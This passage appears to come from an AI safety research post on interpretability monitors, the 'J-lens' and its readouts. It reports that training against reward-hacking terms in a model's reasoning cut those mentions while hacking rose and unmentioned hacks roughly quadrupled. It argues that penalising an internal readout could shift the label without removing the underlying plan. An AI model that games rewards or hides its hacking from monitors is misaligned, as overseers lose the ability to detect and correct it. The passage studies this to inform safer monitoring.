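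This supports the workspace view, because training that affected only what the model would say also changed what it did, partly through words in the J-space. It also shows that developers can shape labels without training on the readout. Here the behaviour improved along with the labels, but the two may not always change together. In the reward-hacking model organism, "fake" and "trick" appeared after training on documents about cheating, before the model had practised any cheating. Similarly, training that taught a model to write well about honesty without making it more honest might put "honest" in its readout, and it would be a mistake to treat the word as evidence of honest behaviour.

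### Penalising what a monitor reads

Developers could also try to remove a worrying label by penalising it. The closest evidence on what might happen comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage Cheng quotes. Google analysed a small existing training run, separate from any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

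During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to it became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone relying on those terms would have thought that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout training, which suggests that pressure on its reasoning caused it to leave more hacks unmentioned in the first run.

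This result concerns written reasoning, where a penalty can directly make particular words less likely. A label read from an internal state isn't part of the output, so the penalty could only affect it indirectly. The J-lens shows what a model is disposed to say, and reflection training changed those dispositions using text alone. Training a model not to write "hack" might therefore also make "hack" less prominent in its J-space, whether or not the model hacked less. Researchers could check this by comparing J-lens readouts from before and after a run like Google's.

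If developers penalised the readout itself, training would put direct pressure on the label. Internal monitors, like monitors of written reasoning, can become less accurate when developers train a model against them. If the model's behaviour depends causally on the concept, training would be more likely to change the word the lens produces than to remove the concept. The model could keep using the same plan in a form that the lens translates into another word, or into none.
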